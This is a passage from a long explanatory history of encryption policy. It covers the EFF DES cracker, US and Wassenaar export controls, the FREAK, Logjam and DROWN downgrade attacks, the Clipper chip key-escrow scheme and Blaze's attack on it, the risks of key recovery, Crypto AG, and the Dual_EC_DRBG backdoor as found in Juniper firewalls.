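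EFF tested these forecasts by building the DES Cracker, an ordinary personal computer connected to a large array of custom chips, with more than 37,000 search units according to Rambus. It took less than a year to build and cost less than $250,000, most of it for one-time research and design. In July 1998 it won a public contest by finding a DES key in 56 hours at 88 billion keys a second, according to EFF. Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length* notes that this was somewhat lucky, because the machine had tried only about 25% of the possible keys. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Twofish Encryption Algorithm* (1998) gives the average as 4.5 days. The machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 13 seconds. In January 1999, it worked with computers around the world to find another DES key in less than 23 hours (EFF, 1999).

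Blaze and colleagues had overestimated how quickly custom chips could find a DES key. They expected $300,000 worth of chips to take three hours, but EFF's machine, built on a slightly smaller budget, took about 36 times as long. They were still right that 56 bits no longer protected against a moderately rich attacker. The committee's ten-year estimate had held for only two years, although a machine that finds about 80 keys a year is still of little use to an ordinary thief. EFF had built the machine partly to rebut US officials' claim that multimillion-dollar computer networks would need months to decrypt one DES message.

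### From 40 bits to almost any length

The committee had advised freeing 56-bit exports, but in October 1996 the Clinton administration offered to allow them only on conditions. For two years from January 1997, companies could export 56-bit products under six-month licences if they committed to developing key recovery, which lets someone other than the user retrieve a key. The government also moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List, but President Clinton's order gave the Justice Department a say in licensing and exempted encryption from the usual rule that officials must consider whether foreigners can buy an equivalent product elsewhere.

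In September 1998, two months after EFF's demonstration, the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products without key recovery after a single review. It also allowed stronger encryption for banks, insurers, medical organisations and online merchants in many friendly countries. The EFF machine was probably only part of the reason. Software companies had lobbied for years, lawsuits over the right to publish source code were moving through the courts, and by 1999 more than half of the House had co-sponsored a bill to loosen export controls on encryption.

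The rules of January 2000 ended the cap. After one technical review, companies could sell products with keys of any length to private buyers abroad, and could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Sales to embargoed countries remained banned.

American exporters had long complained that foreign competitors faced weaker rules. The United States tried to fix this through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 states that agreed in 1996 on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. It replaced CoCom, the Western committee that had restricted trade with communist countries during the Cold War. The lists are not legally binding, and each member decides how to apply them and which exports to license. At first, the lists exempted mass-market software.

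After the United States pressed its competitors' governments for a cap, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed in December 1998 to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits and to free most products with keys of up to 56 bits. They exempted software in the public domain, so Wassenaar controls did not stop anyone in a member state from publishing strong encryption. The United States abandoned its own cap about a year later, and the members dropped the 64-bit limit in December 2000.

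Some encryption exporters must still file an annual report with the US government in 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets companies classify many less sensitive products themselves and ship them immediately. In 2010, BIS replaced a 30-day wait for such products with registration and an annual report. A 2021 amendment exempted many mass-market products from the report. The remaining reports are due by 1 February, in a spreadsheet with 12 columns (BIS's *Annual self-classification*). Under BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 742*, companies also send a copy to an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters.

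Exporters of more sensitive products, such as high-capacity network equipment and tools for breaking into networks, fill in a technical questionnaire. They then generally wait 30 days before shipping to countries outside a list of mostly allied ones, and report many of their sales twice a year. A company that wants to sell codebreaking tools to a foreign government generally needs an individual licence. Key length still matters for mass-market products, which BIS's *Flowchart 2* leaves out of the encryption category if their symmetric keys are shorter than 64 bits.

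Britain also still licenses encryption exports. On 1 December 2026 it stopped issuing a type of open licence specifically for cryptographic goods. Exporters must now apply for a military or dual-use licence, and officials will ask them for more information, according to Military Technologies' *UK stops issuing cryptographic open export licences* (2026).

### The government's case for delay

Intelligence officials knew they could not stop the spread of strong encryption, but they argued that delaying it was valuable. An agency can learn a lot from messages it can read for another five years, and it can use the time to develop other methods. Controls that some people evade can still cause delay. A foreign ministry that wants strong encryption will find it, but most people, including many smugglers and minor officials, use whatever comes with their software.

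The National Research Council committee illustrated this with PGP, a free email encryption program whose author was under investigation by federal prosecutors until January 1996. It wrote that two copies abroad posed no plausible threat, but 20 million might. On this view, the controls worked as long as the popular products stayed weak, even if strong foreign products existed.

Two surveys of foreign encryption products reached different conclusions, each favorable to its sponsor, but both could be right because they covered different kinds of product. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company that sold encryption, had counted 1,181 separate encryption products worldwide by March 1996, including American ones, and judged the foreign ones comparable in quality. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, published that January, looked for encryption inside word processors,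 databases and other general-purpose software, and found no foreign-made examples.

The company had obtained fewer than 10% of the products in its survey and knew the rest from brochures and manuals. The committee read some of these and found serious flaws in the products. A Danish product was advertised as using DES but made its key from eight typed characters. If a customer used only lower-case letters, there were about 209 billion possible keys (26^8), fewer than with a 40-bit key. American products were not clearly better. A reviewer with no training in cryptography had opened protected files from four of eight popular American programs in less than two hours.

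The foreign supply of encryption products grew. By December 1997, Trusted Information Systems had found 281 foreign products that used the DES cipher, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The German company Brokat sold banks software that added 128-bit encryption to the weak export versions of American browsers. In 2016, Bruce Schneier and two colleagues counted 865 encryption products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. A new American cap would leave foreign customers with far more alternatives than they had in 1996.

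### What it cost and what agencies gained

Estimates of the cost to American companies came mostly from their own trade groups. The National Research Council report lists several:

- The Business Software Alliance estimated in 1993 that $6 billion to $9 billion of American companies' revenue was at risk.
- The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer makers, estimated that by 2000 its industry could have $3 billion to $6 billion a year at stake in encryption products and another $30 billion to $60 billion in the computer systems sold with them.
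- The Software Publishers Association cited a survey by the National Computer Security Association that found $160 million of known losses in 1993.

The first two estimates are of sales that companies might lose, while the third is of losses they said they had already suffered. Even the reported losses are hard to verify. A foreign customer may choose a local supplier for stronger encryption or a lower price, and may not tell the company that lost the sale which it was. If a company loses the sale of a whole computer system because of one encryption feature, it can count the loss as the price of the feature or of the system. The committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It settled on a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year and expected that figure to grow.

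The controls probably kept ordinary foreign communications easier for agencies to read for several years. The committee agreed that they had slowed the use of encryption abroad, since they limited sales of American products and few foreign companies had offered alternatives. Nobody outside the agencies can say how much useful intelligence this produced. The major powers were largely unaffected, because they designed their own systems.

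It is also unclear how much of the delay the controls caused. Encryption was rare in the United States too, where any strength was legal, and it remained rare after 2000. Google did not encrypt all Gmail connections by default until January 2010. Inconvenience and lack of interest evidently held encryption back as well.

The controls more certainly gave the government information, because American companies had to explain their products in detail to get a licence and often supplied source code. The committee warned that the NSA would lose this information if strict controls drove customers to foreign suppliers. The controls had already damaged the agency's knowledge of American industry in another way. Officials believed their relations with companies were fairly good, but several companies told the committee in confidence that they kept quiet for fear of harming their next licence application.

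Delaying the spread of strong encryption was a reasonable aim in 1992, when few people outside banks and governments used encryption. It became harder to defend each year as Americans shopped and worked online with 40-bit keys, because foreign spies and criminals could try every possible key as easily as the NSA could. The benefit of delay was also temporary, but some of the weak encryption remained 15 years after the rules ended.

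### FREAK and Logjam

When a phone connects to a bank's website, they first agree on which encryption methods to use. In the 1990s engineers added export-grade methods to the options so that American servers could communicate with foreign browsers. After 2000 nobody needed these methods, but many operators never switched them off. In 2015 two teams of researchers showed how to force modern software to use them.

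In the FREAK attack, made public in March 2015, the attacker controls part of the network between the phone and the bank, for example a café's Wi-Fi. It proceeds as follows:

1. The phone asks for normal RSA encryption, and the attacker changes the request to export-grade RSA.
2. The bank's server replies with a 512-bit public key, the longest that the 1992 agreement allowed, and signs it with its real key.
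3. The phone never asked for a short key and should refuse it, but flawed software in Android's browser, Apple's Safari and others accepted it.
4. The phone uses the short key to send the secret from which both sides will compute their session keys. An attacker who has found the two primes behind the short key can read that secret, and with it the rest of the connection.

The phone and server finish by comparing summaries of the messages they have exchanged to detect tampering, but the attacker now knows the secret and can forge the summaries. Finding the short key's primes took about seven and a half hours and cost roughly $100 in rented computing. Many servers kept using the same key until somebody restarted them, so an attacker could find the primes in advance.

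University of Michigan researchers found that 36.7% of websites with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade RSA when the attack became public. Among the million most popular domains, the share was 9.6%. The NSA's public website also accepted it, and the attack's discoverers used that site for their demonstration. A visitor was at risk only if they used a flawed browser and an attacker was on the network, so the share of connections exposed was far smaller than these percentages.

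Logjam, an attack that David Adrian and colleagues described in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), did the same to Diffie-Hellman, the method that turned 15 and 11 into a shared 8 in the earlier example. The attacker again changes the phone's request, and the server answers with a 512-bit prime, which has the same role as the 17 in that example. The server signs the numbers it sends but not the name of the method, so the phone cannot tell that the server is using an export-grade one. The flaw was in the protocol, so even a browser that followed the standard correctly could be vulnerable.

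Most of the work of breaking Diffie-Hellman depends only on the prime, not on the two sides' secret numbers. After a week of calculations for one 512-bit prime, the researchers needed about a minute to break each connection that used it. They found that 8.4% of the million most popular domains were vulnerable, and that 82% of the vulnerable servers shared a single prime. Browser makers responded by refusing such short primes.

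In March 2016, researchers disclosed another attack that exploited 40-bit ciphers. The attack, called DROWN, used servers that still accepted an obsolete protocol with these export-grade ciphers to decrypt recorded connections that had used modern encryption. It took less than eight hours and $440 of rented computing, and about a third of all servers offering encrypted web connections were vulnerable.

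## Key escrow: the Clipper chip and what followed

Export controls kept strong encryption out of many products sold abroad, but Americans could still buy it at home. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. Blaze, a cryptographer who worked at AT&T at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative chip with a stronger cipher and a spare key for the government. AT&T switched to the new chip and recalled the DES model, and in return the government agreed to buy a significant number of the new devices.

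The White House announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. It was the first large test of key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of a decryption key, or parts of it, for release to authorised officials. Manufacturers could export Clipper products to most foreign customers, although the chip's 80-bit keys were twice as long as those the government allowed in ordinary exported software. In February 1994 the government adopted the design as a voluntary standard for encrypting federal agencies' sensitive but unclassified calls, faxes and data.

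### A Clipper call

Suppose a drug dealer and a supplier each own the AT&T device. One of them presses a button, and the devices use Diffie-Hellman to agree on an 80-bit session key for that call. Each screen shows four characters computed from the key, and the callers read them aloud to check that nobody is intercepting the exchange. The devices then digitize the speech and encrypt it with Skipjack, a symmetric cipher that the NSA designed and kept secret.

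The receiving chip will not decrypt anything until it receives a 128-bit package called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). *Key Escrowing Today*, a 1994 article by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, explains how the sending chip builds it. Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had reviewed the system at the government's invitation, and Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST.

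1. The chip encrypts the session key with its own chip key, an 80-bit number that no other chip has.
2. It adds its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number that lets the receiving chip detect tampering.
3. It encrypts the whole package with a family key, which all the chips share.

The receiving chip can remove the outer layer with the family key and test the checksum. It cannot decrypt the copy of the session key inside because it does not have the sender's chip key. The two devices have already agreed on the session key, so the copy is included only for the government's use.

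Skipjack had to stay secret for the escrow to work, because anyone who knew the cipher could have built it into a product without escrowing the keys. To reassure the public, the government let Denning and four other outside experts examine it, and they found no significant risk that it contained a hidden trapdoor or could be broken by a known shortcut. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998. Academics soon found an attack on a version with one of its 32 rounds removed, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher.

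### Two halves of a key

NIST held one half of each chip key, and an office of the Treasury Department held the other. The system produced the halves with XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. Here is an example with 8 bits instead of 80:

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Chip key | 10110010 |
| NIST's half, chosen at random | 01101100 |
| Treasury's half, the XOR of the two above | 11011110 |

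XORing the two halves produces the chip key. An agency with only one half learns nothing about the key, because every possible chip key matches some value of the other half. If each agency had held 40 bits of the key, either could have found the rest by trying 2^40 possibilities, no more than for an export-grade key.

Officers from both agencies watched a machine in a secure room program about 120 chips an hour. They took the key halves away on floppy disks, encrypted and in tamper-evident packages, and kept four copies of each in safes that took two people to open.

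To listen to the dealer's call, police would go through these steps:

1. They get a court order for a wiretap, and the phone company sends the calls to a monitoring site.
2. A special PC at the site, which holds the family key, opens the LEAF and displays the chip's serial number.
3. The police send both escrow agents a certificate with the serial number, the legal authority for the wiretap and its duration. A government lawyer confirms that authority.
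4. Two officers from each agency take the disks out of the safes and carry them to the site.
5. The PC combines the halves into the chip key, uses that to decrypt the session key, and uses the session key to decrypt the call. Both devices use the same session key, so either chip's key opens both sides of the conversation.
6. The police erase the chip key by the end of the authorised period and send both agencies confirmation.

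A planned automated version would have let police decrypt calls within two hours of a request. When Denning and Smid wrote in September 1994, the agencies had not yet released a key for a real wiretap.

### Blaze's attack

Matt Blaze found a way to use Skipjack without giving the government a working copy of the key. NSA staff had lent him a prototype PC card for encrypting email and files, and had agreed that he could publish what he found. The card contained a more advanced relative of the Clipper chip. Blaze pointed out in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that the receiving chip can check a LEAF only by its 16-bit checksum, which has just 65,536 possible values.

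A random string of 128 bits therefore has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. The sender cannot compute a correct checksum without the family key, but the sender's own card will test any LEAF it receives. Blaze's software fed random strings to the card until it accepted one, which takes 65,536 tries on average, and used that string in place of the real LEAF. The recipient's card accepts it too. A wiretapper who opens it finds a valid checksum, but only random bits where the serial number and session key should be.

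Each try took 38 milliseconds, so the average search took about 42 minutes. Sixty cards working in parallel would cut that to less than 45 seconds. Blaze built the attack into a program for storing encrypted files, where the delay hardly matters because the user can carry on working. The attack was impractical for phone calls because AT&T's device gave its owner no way to test LEAFs and timed out if a valid one did not arrive quickly.

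Two people who both wanted to avoid government eavesdropping did not need to search for a LEAF. The recipient's card could generate and load its own, so the sender never had to transmit one.

The attack blocked official access but did not break the cipher. Nobody could use it to read another person's messages, and Blaze noted that it made users slightly safer by removing a copy of their key. Castro, arguing against limits on AI codebreaking research, cites the attack as proof that government safeguards can create security weaknesses. Escrow can create them, but Blaze's attack is poor evidence of this because it hindered only wiretappers.

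The government played down the discovery. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, published in June 1994, said that the designers had known a determined user could disable the access feature. It added that anyone who wanted to avoid government access would choose a simpler method, such as a device without escrow or a second layer of encryption. This was probably right, but it was an awkward defence because it implied that criminals could easily avoid a system meant to catch them.

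The flaw was fixable. NIST planned to make production cards pause or lock up after too many bad LEAFs, although Blaze warned that an enemy could then disable a card by adding noise to the connection. A longer checksum would have been a better solution. With 32 bits, the average search on one card would have taken about five years. Blaze suggested making room for the extra bits by leaving 16 bits of the session key out of the LEAF. Police could recover those 16 bits in a few seconds by trying all 65,536 possibilities.

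By then the damage to Clipper's reputation was done. *The New York Times* had reported the flaw at the top of its front page.

### The case for escrow

Denning was Clipper's best-known academic defender, but she had not always sided with the government. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Says She Can't Crack the Clipper Chip*, in 1990 she helped defend a student whom federal prosecutors had charged with publishing a stolen phone company document, and the prosecutors dropped the case.

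Denning made the fullest case for the chip to a House subcommittee in May 1994, in *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Technology, Environment, and Aviation*. Most phone calls then were unencrypted, so a corrupt official or a private detective with access to the line could listen in. Neither could understand a Clipper user's calls without both halves of the key, and the escrow agencies' records should expose any misuse. Denning therefore expected the chip to protect people from illegal government wiretaps much better than anything they had.

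The government was also looking for a successor to DES, and federal standards tend to spread. If it endorsed strong encryption without government access, it would help defeat its own courts' wiretap orders. Denning acknowledged that people could buy other products, but thought it irresponsible for the government to promote them when it had technology that provided both strong encryption and access.

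Denning argued in the testimony that adopting escrow would be an easier mistake to undo than rejecting it. If escrow turned out to be unsafe, the agencies could destroy the keys and users would still have a strong cipher, but adding escrow after the country had adopted strong encryption without it would be extremely difficult. She was right about the difficulty of adding escrow later, as governments have found ever since. Her claim that escrow could be undone was weaker, because users would have had to trust that the agencies had destroyed every copy of the keys.

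Critics asked why a criminal would buy a phone that the government had said it could tap. The administration's answer was to make escrowed encryption cheap and common. This plan had some merit, because criminals had used ordinary phones for decades despite knowing that police could tap them. Those phones were convenient, and everyone they needed to call had one. Clipper could work the same way, but only if most people who wanted encryption chose it, and the administration had promised to keep it voluntary.

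Denning also predicted severe harm to society if unescrowed encryption spread. Blaze argued in his memoir that this had not happened. He cited the latest wiretap report, in which investigators had encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it had not stopped them in any of the six. That was a fair reading in 2011, but the much higher wiretap figures for 2025 make Denning's warning look more plausible now.

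### Security, cost and foreign buyers

NIST invited comments on the standard before adopting it. Its *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) reports that 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals replied, nearly all in opposition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation collected and forwarded 225 of those comments, most of which repeated its points. The comments therefore show how strongly the chip's opponents felt, but not how many Americans agreed with them.

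A *Time*/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans in early 1994 is better evidence. Two-thirds said protecting the privacy of phone calls mattered more than preserving police wiretaps, and 80% opposed Clipper once they had heard about it. Many had probably not heard of the chip before the interviewer described it, so their views may not have been firm. But the result gave politicians little reason to defend the plan.

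Some security objections concerned the chip key, because police who had it could decrypt everything the device had ever sent or would send, including calls outside the period the court had authorised. NIST replied that agencies would control this through procedures, and that later chips could add technical limits. Denning opposed releasing a separate key for every conversation, because a busy wiretap might involve hundreds a day.

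The secret cipher was another worry, because it would stay secret only as long as the chip resisted reverse engineering. NIST estimated that a specialised laboratory would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to reverse-engineer the chip, which a foreign government or a large company could afford. Doing so would not have revealed other users' chip keys, but it could have let someone make compatible phones without the spare key.

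NIST expected to spend about $14 million setting up the escrow system and $16 million a year running it. Users would bear the cost of the chip itself, which Denning expected to be $10 in large quantities. Meanwhile, ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt in software, without special hardware, at almost no extra cost.

The main benefit the government offered manufacturers was permission to export, but foreign customers, such as a German bank or an Indian ministry, had the best reason to refuse a phone whose keys were held in Washington. In *It Came From Planet Clipper*, the law professor Michael Froomkin warns that American products built for wiretapping would lose sales wherever customers could buy a local alternative.

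Americans had doubts about the escrow agencies too. Both agencies belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI, which would be the first to ask for keys. Two hundred of the individuals who wrote to NIST also wanted a guarantee that a voluntary standard would not lead to a ban on other encryption. NIST answered that the administration would not propose such a law. In 1997, however, the FBI's director told Congress that he favoured mandatory access, and a House committee approved a bill to ban the sale of encryption without such access from 2000. The bill did not become law.

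### Few buyers

AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the chip. The device cost more than $1,000, and both callers needed one. The Justice Department bought about 9,000, far more than any other buyer. NIST acknowledged that the government would pay for some of its devices from a fund of assets confiscated from criminals.

These sales figures show that government orders were not enough to create a market. They do not prove that customers rejected escrow, because few people in 1994 would have paid $1,000 to encrypt their calls by any method, and AT&T withdrew the DES version before anyone could compare the two. The government withdrew the standard as obsolete in October 2015, according to the archived copy of NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994).

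### From government safes to private recovery agents

The administration began looking for alternatives within months of adopting the standard. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore wrote to a member of Congress that an escrow system for computer networks could use published ciphers, run in software and let private companies hold the keys. Officials increasingly called the idea key recovery, and from 1997 they used export permission to encourage companies to build it.

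In a typical design, the sender's software encrypts each session key with the public key of a recovery agent and attaches the result to the message. The attachment serves the same purpose as the LEAF, but the agent might be a security company or a department of the user's own employer. Supporters argued that businesses needed such a service anyway, so that they could still open their files if an employee died or left in anger.

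In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists disputed this in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). The group included Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA. They accepted that some companies wanted spare keys, but found little overlap between that need and the government's:

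| | What a business wants | What the government wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Stored files | Stored files, calls and messages |
| Secrecy | Recovery with the user's knowledge | Recovery without the user's knowledge |
| Speed | Usually during working hours | Within two hours, day or night |
| Coverage | Files it cannot afford to lose | Nearly all encryption, worldwide |

Phone calls are the clearest example of encryption that doesn't need key recovery. If two phones lose the key to a conversation, they can agree on a new one at once, so only an eavesdropper needs a spare. Signature keys don't need recovery either, because the owner of a lost key can get another. A spare copy would do harm, since a signature proves little if somebody else could have made it.

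### The risks of keeping spare keys

Abelson and colleagues argued that the danger came from the government's requirements rather than any particular design. To give police quick, secret access to everyone's messages, somebody has to protect a very sensitive key, or a collection of keys, for years while keeping it ready for use.

Such a collection of keys gives thieves a new target. A thief who wants one company's secrets normally has to break into that company, but a recovery agent may hold the keys of thousands. In the simple design described above, a single stolen key could open every message that the agent's customers had sent. Each message would also name the agent to approach, so thieves as well as police would know where to look. Splitting keys, as Clipper did, reduces this risk, but the police would still have to put the whole key together somewhere, and Abelson and colleagues expected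 splitting to at least double the agents' costs.

Key recovery also destroys forward secrecy, which keeps earlier conversations safe if a key is stolen later. The phone and the bank's server get this protection by deleting their secret numbers after each visit. With key recovery, someone must keep a means of decrypting each recorded conversation for as long as police might ask for it. A thief who broke into a recovery agent's systems in 2005 could have read calls recorded in 1998. Users would also have to worry that the agent might cut its security budget, go bankrupt or sell itself to a competitor.

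A worldwide key recovery system would be far larger than Clipper, whose keys were kept on floppy disks in safes. Abelson and colleagues expected it to involve thousands of recovery agents, millions of users and hundreds of billions of session keys. The United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies, any of which might request a key. For each request, a clerk or a computer would have two hours to establish that the officer was genuine, that the court order was valid and still in force, and that the key belonged to the right person. Forged documents are common, and digital signatures would not solve the problem, because a criminal who stole one officer's signature key could use it to request many other keys.

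Some of the people with access would abuse it, whether out of greed, out of conviction or under blackmail. Abelson and colleagues also suggested that a national police force might use its powers to help its own country's companies. In an ordinary business, the owner of a key is the first to notice its misuse, but secret access removes that check. Clipper's designers had guarded against insiders by ensuring that no officer could open a safe alone, but such precautions are slow and expensive, and a two-hour deadline leaves less time for them.

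The second edition, *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998), said that nobody had published a substantive reply to the first. Critics had pointed to the companies already developing key recovery products. The paper replied that those products mostly served narrow purposes, and that the government's export tests checked whether police could get a key, not whether anyone else could.

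Abelson and colleagues deliberately left out the benefits to police, so they could not show that the drawbacks of key recovery outweighed them. Their cost estimate, "potentially many billions of dollars", did not come from a detailed calculation. They claimed that nobody yet knew how to build secure key recovery on that scale, not that it was impossible. But they were right to put the burden of proof on supporters of key recovery, because a failure would harm people who had done nothing to attract police attention.

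No government built the worldwide system, so nobody knows how often it would have failed. Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems* describes the Key Recovery Alliance as a group of 30 international firms that broke up in 1999 under pressure from civil rights groups. The looser export rules of late 1998 probably contributed to the breakup too, because they gave companies less reason to develop key recovery.

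### What a better design could have fixed

Blaze's attack exploited a design error, and a longer checksum would have stopped it. Engineers could also have given police a key that worked only for the authorised dates. But these changes probably would not have saved Clipper. The attack did not work on AT&T's telephone device, the only full product, and hardly anyone outside the government bought that device. Blaze wrote in 2011 that escrow would probably have failed even with a more robust mechanism.

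No checksum could stop two people from encrypting a message with other software before passing it to the chip. The government would have had to ban such software or rely on most criminals not bothering to use it.

Software escrow would have been much cheaper for users than a special chip and could have used a published cipher, but it would have been harder to enforce. Anyone able to remove the recovery feature could have shared the modified software online. The government chose expensive, secret hardware largely because it was harder to tamper with. Even free escrow software would have added risk without benefiting callers, who have no use for a spare key once a call has ended.

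Distrust of the escrow agencies was partly a design problem. The government could have given one half of each key to the courts, or to a private body that the user chose, and this might have satisfied some Americans. But no choice of key holder could have given the American government secret access to foreign customers' calls and also assured those customers that it had none. A French company might have accepted a French escrow agent, but then the FBI and the NSA would have needed French cooperation to decrypt its calls, and the NSA could not have listened in secret.

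## Secretly weakened standards and products

Clipper's designers disclosed that the government would hold a copy of the decryption keys, and hardly anyone bought the Clipper phone. Intelligence agencies have also weakened encryption without telling its users, by secretly owning a manufacturer or shaping a public standard. A hidden weakness needs no new law, works abroad and doesn't deter customers, but the agency that plants it may not know who else has found it.

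### Crypto AG

The Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin founded Crypto AG, a Swiss company that became one of the world's leading makers of cipher machines. Hagelin began cooperating with US intelligence in the 1950s, and in 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly took over the company. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), which draws on a leaked CIA history, reports that the company sold machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. The BND sold its share to the CIA in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, and the CIA continued the operation until 2018.

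An electronic cipher machine like those Crypto AG sold uses its key to produce a long stream of random-looking characters, which it combines with the message. The receiver's machine produces the same stream and removes it. The NSA designed some of Crypto AG's machines so that the stream seemed endless but repeated soon enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. When a machine uses the same part of the stream on two pieces of text, a codebreaker can subtract one result from the other to cancel out the stream. This leaves a mixture of the two texts, which the codebreaker can separate by guessing likely words. A customer who took the machine apart would have had trouble seeing the weakness, because it was in the design and required no hidden transmitter or master key.

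According to Miller, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded in the 1980s came from Crypto AG machines. American spies monitored Iran's leaders during the 1979 hostage crisis and passed intelligence about Argentina's forces to Britain during the Falklands War. The Soviet Union and China suspected that the company had ties to the West and never bought from it.

Other countries also learned to read the weak machines. Five European intelligence services exchanged details of the weakened algorithms through an alliance called Maximator. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translated summary of a parliamentary inquiry, describes how Switzerland's foreign intelligence service learned about the company's owners in 1993 and set out to break the machines' encryption itself. It succeeded with American consent and, according to Swissinfo,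 had access from 2002, but it did not tell the responsible ministers until 2019. Crypto AG apparently never sold weak machines to the Swiss government, but another Swiss company, Omnisec, did, and its customers included the Swiss intelligence services.

### A generator with a secret number

Anyone who discovered the flaw in a Crypto AG machine could exploit it. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA wrote, allowed a weakness that only the holder of a secret number could exploit. The agency calls this kind of weakness "NOBUS", short for "nobody but us".

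In the earlier example, the phone picked the secret number 6 to agree on a key with the bank. Real devices get such numbers from a generator that turns a little physical randomness into as many numbers as they need. The generator keeps a secret internal state, which it updates after each output. A device sends some outputs openly at the start of a connection and uses others as secret keys. An eavesdropper who could work out the internal state from a public output could therefore compute the next keys.

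Dual_EC_DRBG uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but there is no publicly known practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. If the state is *s*, the generator does two things:

- It multiplies Q by *s*, takes the horizontal coordinate of the resulting point, drops 16 of its 256 bits and outputs the rest.
- It multiplies P by *s* and takes the horizontal coordinate of that point as its next state.

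Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain how that person can recover the state:

1. They observe one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits.
2. For each possibility, they use the curve's equation to find the whole point. The right one is *s*Q. The equation allows two points, but both lead to the same answer.
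3. They multiply this point by *d*. Since *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, they now have the point from which the generator takes its next state.
4. They compute the following outputs and compare them with something else the device has sent, to check that they guessed the missing bits correctly.

The same trick works with the small numbers from the first example, using powers in place of multiples and taking remainders after division by 17. Everybody knows 17, Q = 3 and P = 7, but only the designer knows that 3 to the power 11 leaves a remainder of 7. If the state is 9, the generator outputs 14, the remainder of 3 to the power 9. Its next state is 10, the remainder of 7 to the power 9. The designer, who has seen only the 14, raises it to the power 11, takes the remainder and also gets 10.

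Nobody has published *d* for the standard's points. To test whether the attack worked in practice, Bernstein, his colleagues and other researchers replaced those points with their own in several widely used encryption libraries. Using a 16-processor cluster, they broke a connection made with one library from the company RSA Security in less than three seconds. Breaking a connection made with Microsoft's library took up to three hours.

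### How it became a standard

In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had nearly finished a random number generator standard that did not include Dual_EC_DRBG. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included it. ISO published its standard with the generator in 2005, and NIST did the same in June 2006.

In October 2004 the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for "some random private key", which is the kind of number an attacker would need. Q could have been generated in a way that made such a number much harder to know, but the NSA had rejected that idea and told Johnson not to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later said he had not understood why this mattered. When the subject came up in the standards committee,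 the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

NIST added instructions for users who wanted to generate their own points, but advised against it and refused to certify products that did. It also kept the generator after academics showed in 2006 that its output was not properly random.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible backdoor in August 2007. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number. Most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use such a slow and suspect generator, but dozens of commercial products included it when the Snowden documents revived the subject in September 2013. RSA Security's software used it by default, and Reuters reported that December that the NSA had paid the company $10 million in a deal to make it the default. NIST advised against using the generator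 in September 2013 and withdrew it in 2014. According to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), NIST explained that it "no longer had full trust in the base assumptions" behind the algorithm's security.

Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive side, gave an innocent explanation in May 2014. He said the agency had wanted the generator for its own use, expected others to avoid it because it was ugly and slow, and did not mind if they chose different points. He also challenged critics to show that the attack worked in real life, although researchers had posted their demonstration a month earlier.

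This explanation is hard to reconcile with the certification rule or the payment to RSA Security. *The New York Times* also reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. No direct proof that the NSA kept *d* is public, but there is strong evidence that it meant to weaken the standard.

### Juniper's changed constant

Juniper Networks added Dual_EC_DRBG to its NetScreen firewalls in 2008, a year after the public warning. The firewalls also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between sites such as a company's offices. Three Juniper employees and a former senior US intelligence official told Bloomberg that the Defense Department had made the generator a condition of some future contracts.

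Juniper intended to have two safeguards for Dual_EC_DRBG: its own Q in place of the NSA's, and a second generator that would process the output so that eavesdroppers never saw the raw numbers. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, found that the second safeguard had never worked in the default configuration. The two generators shared a counter, which the first set to its final value, so the software skipped the second and sent out raw Dual_EC_DRBG output. The same release also lengthened the random values that the firewall sent openly from 20 bytes to 32, more than the roughly 26 bytes the attack needs. The laboratory that certified the product missed the counter fault.

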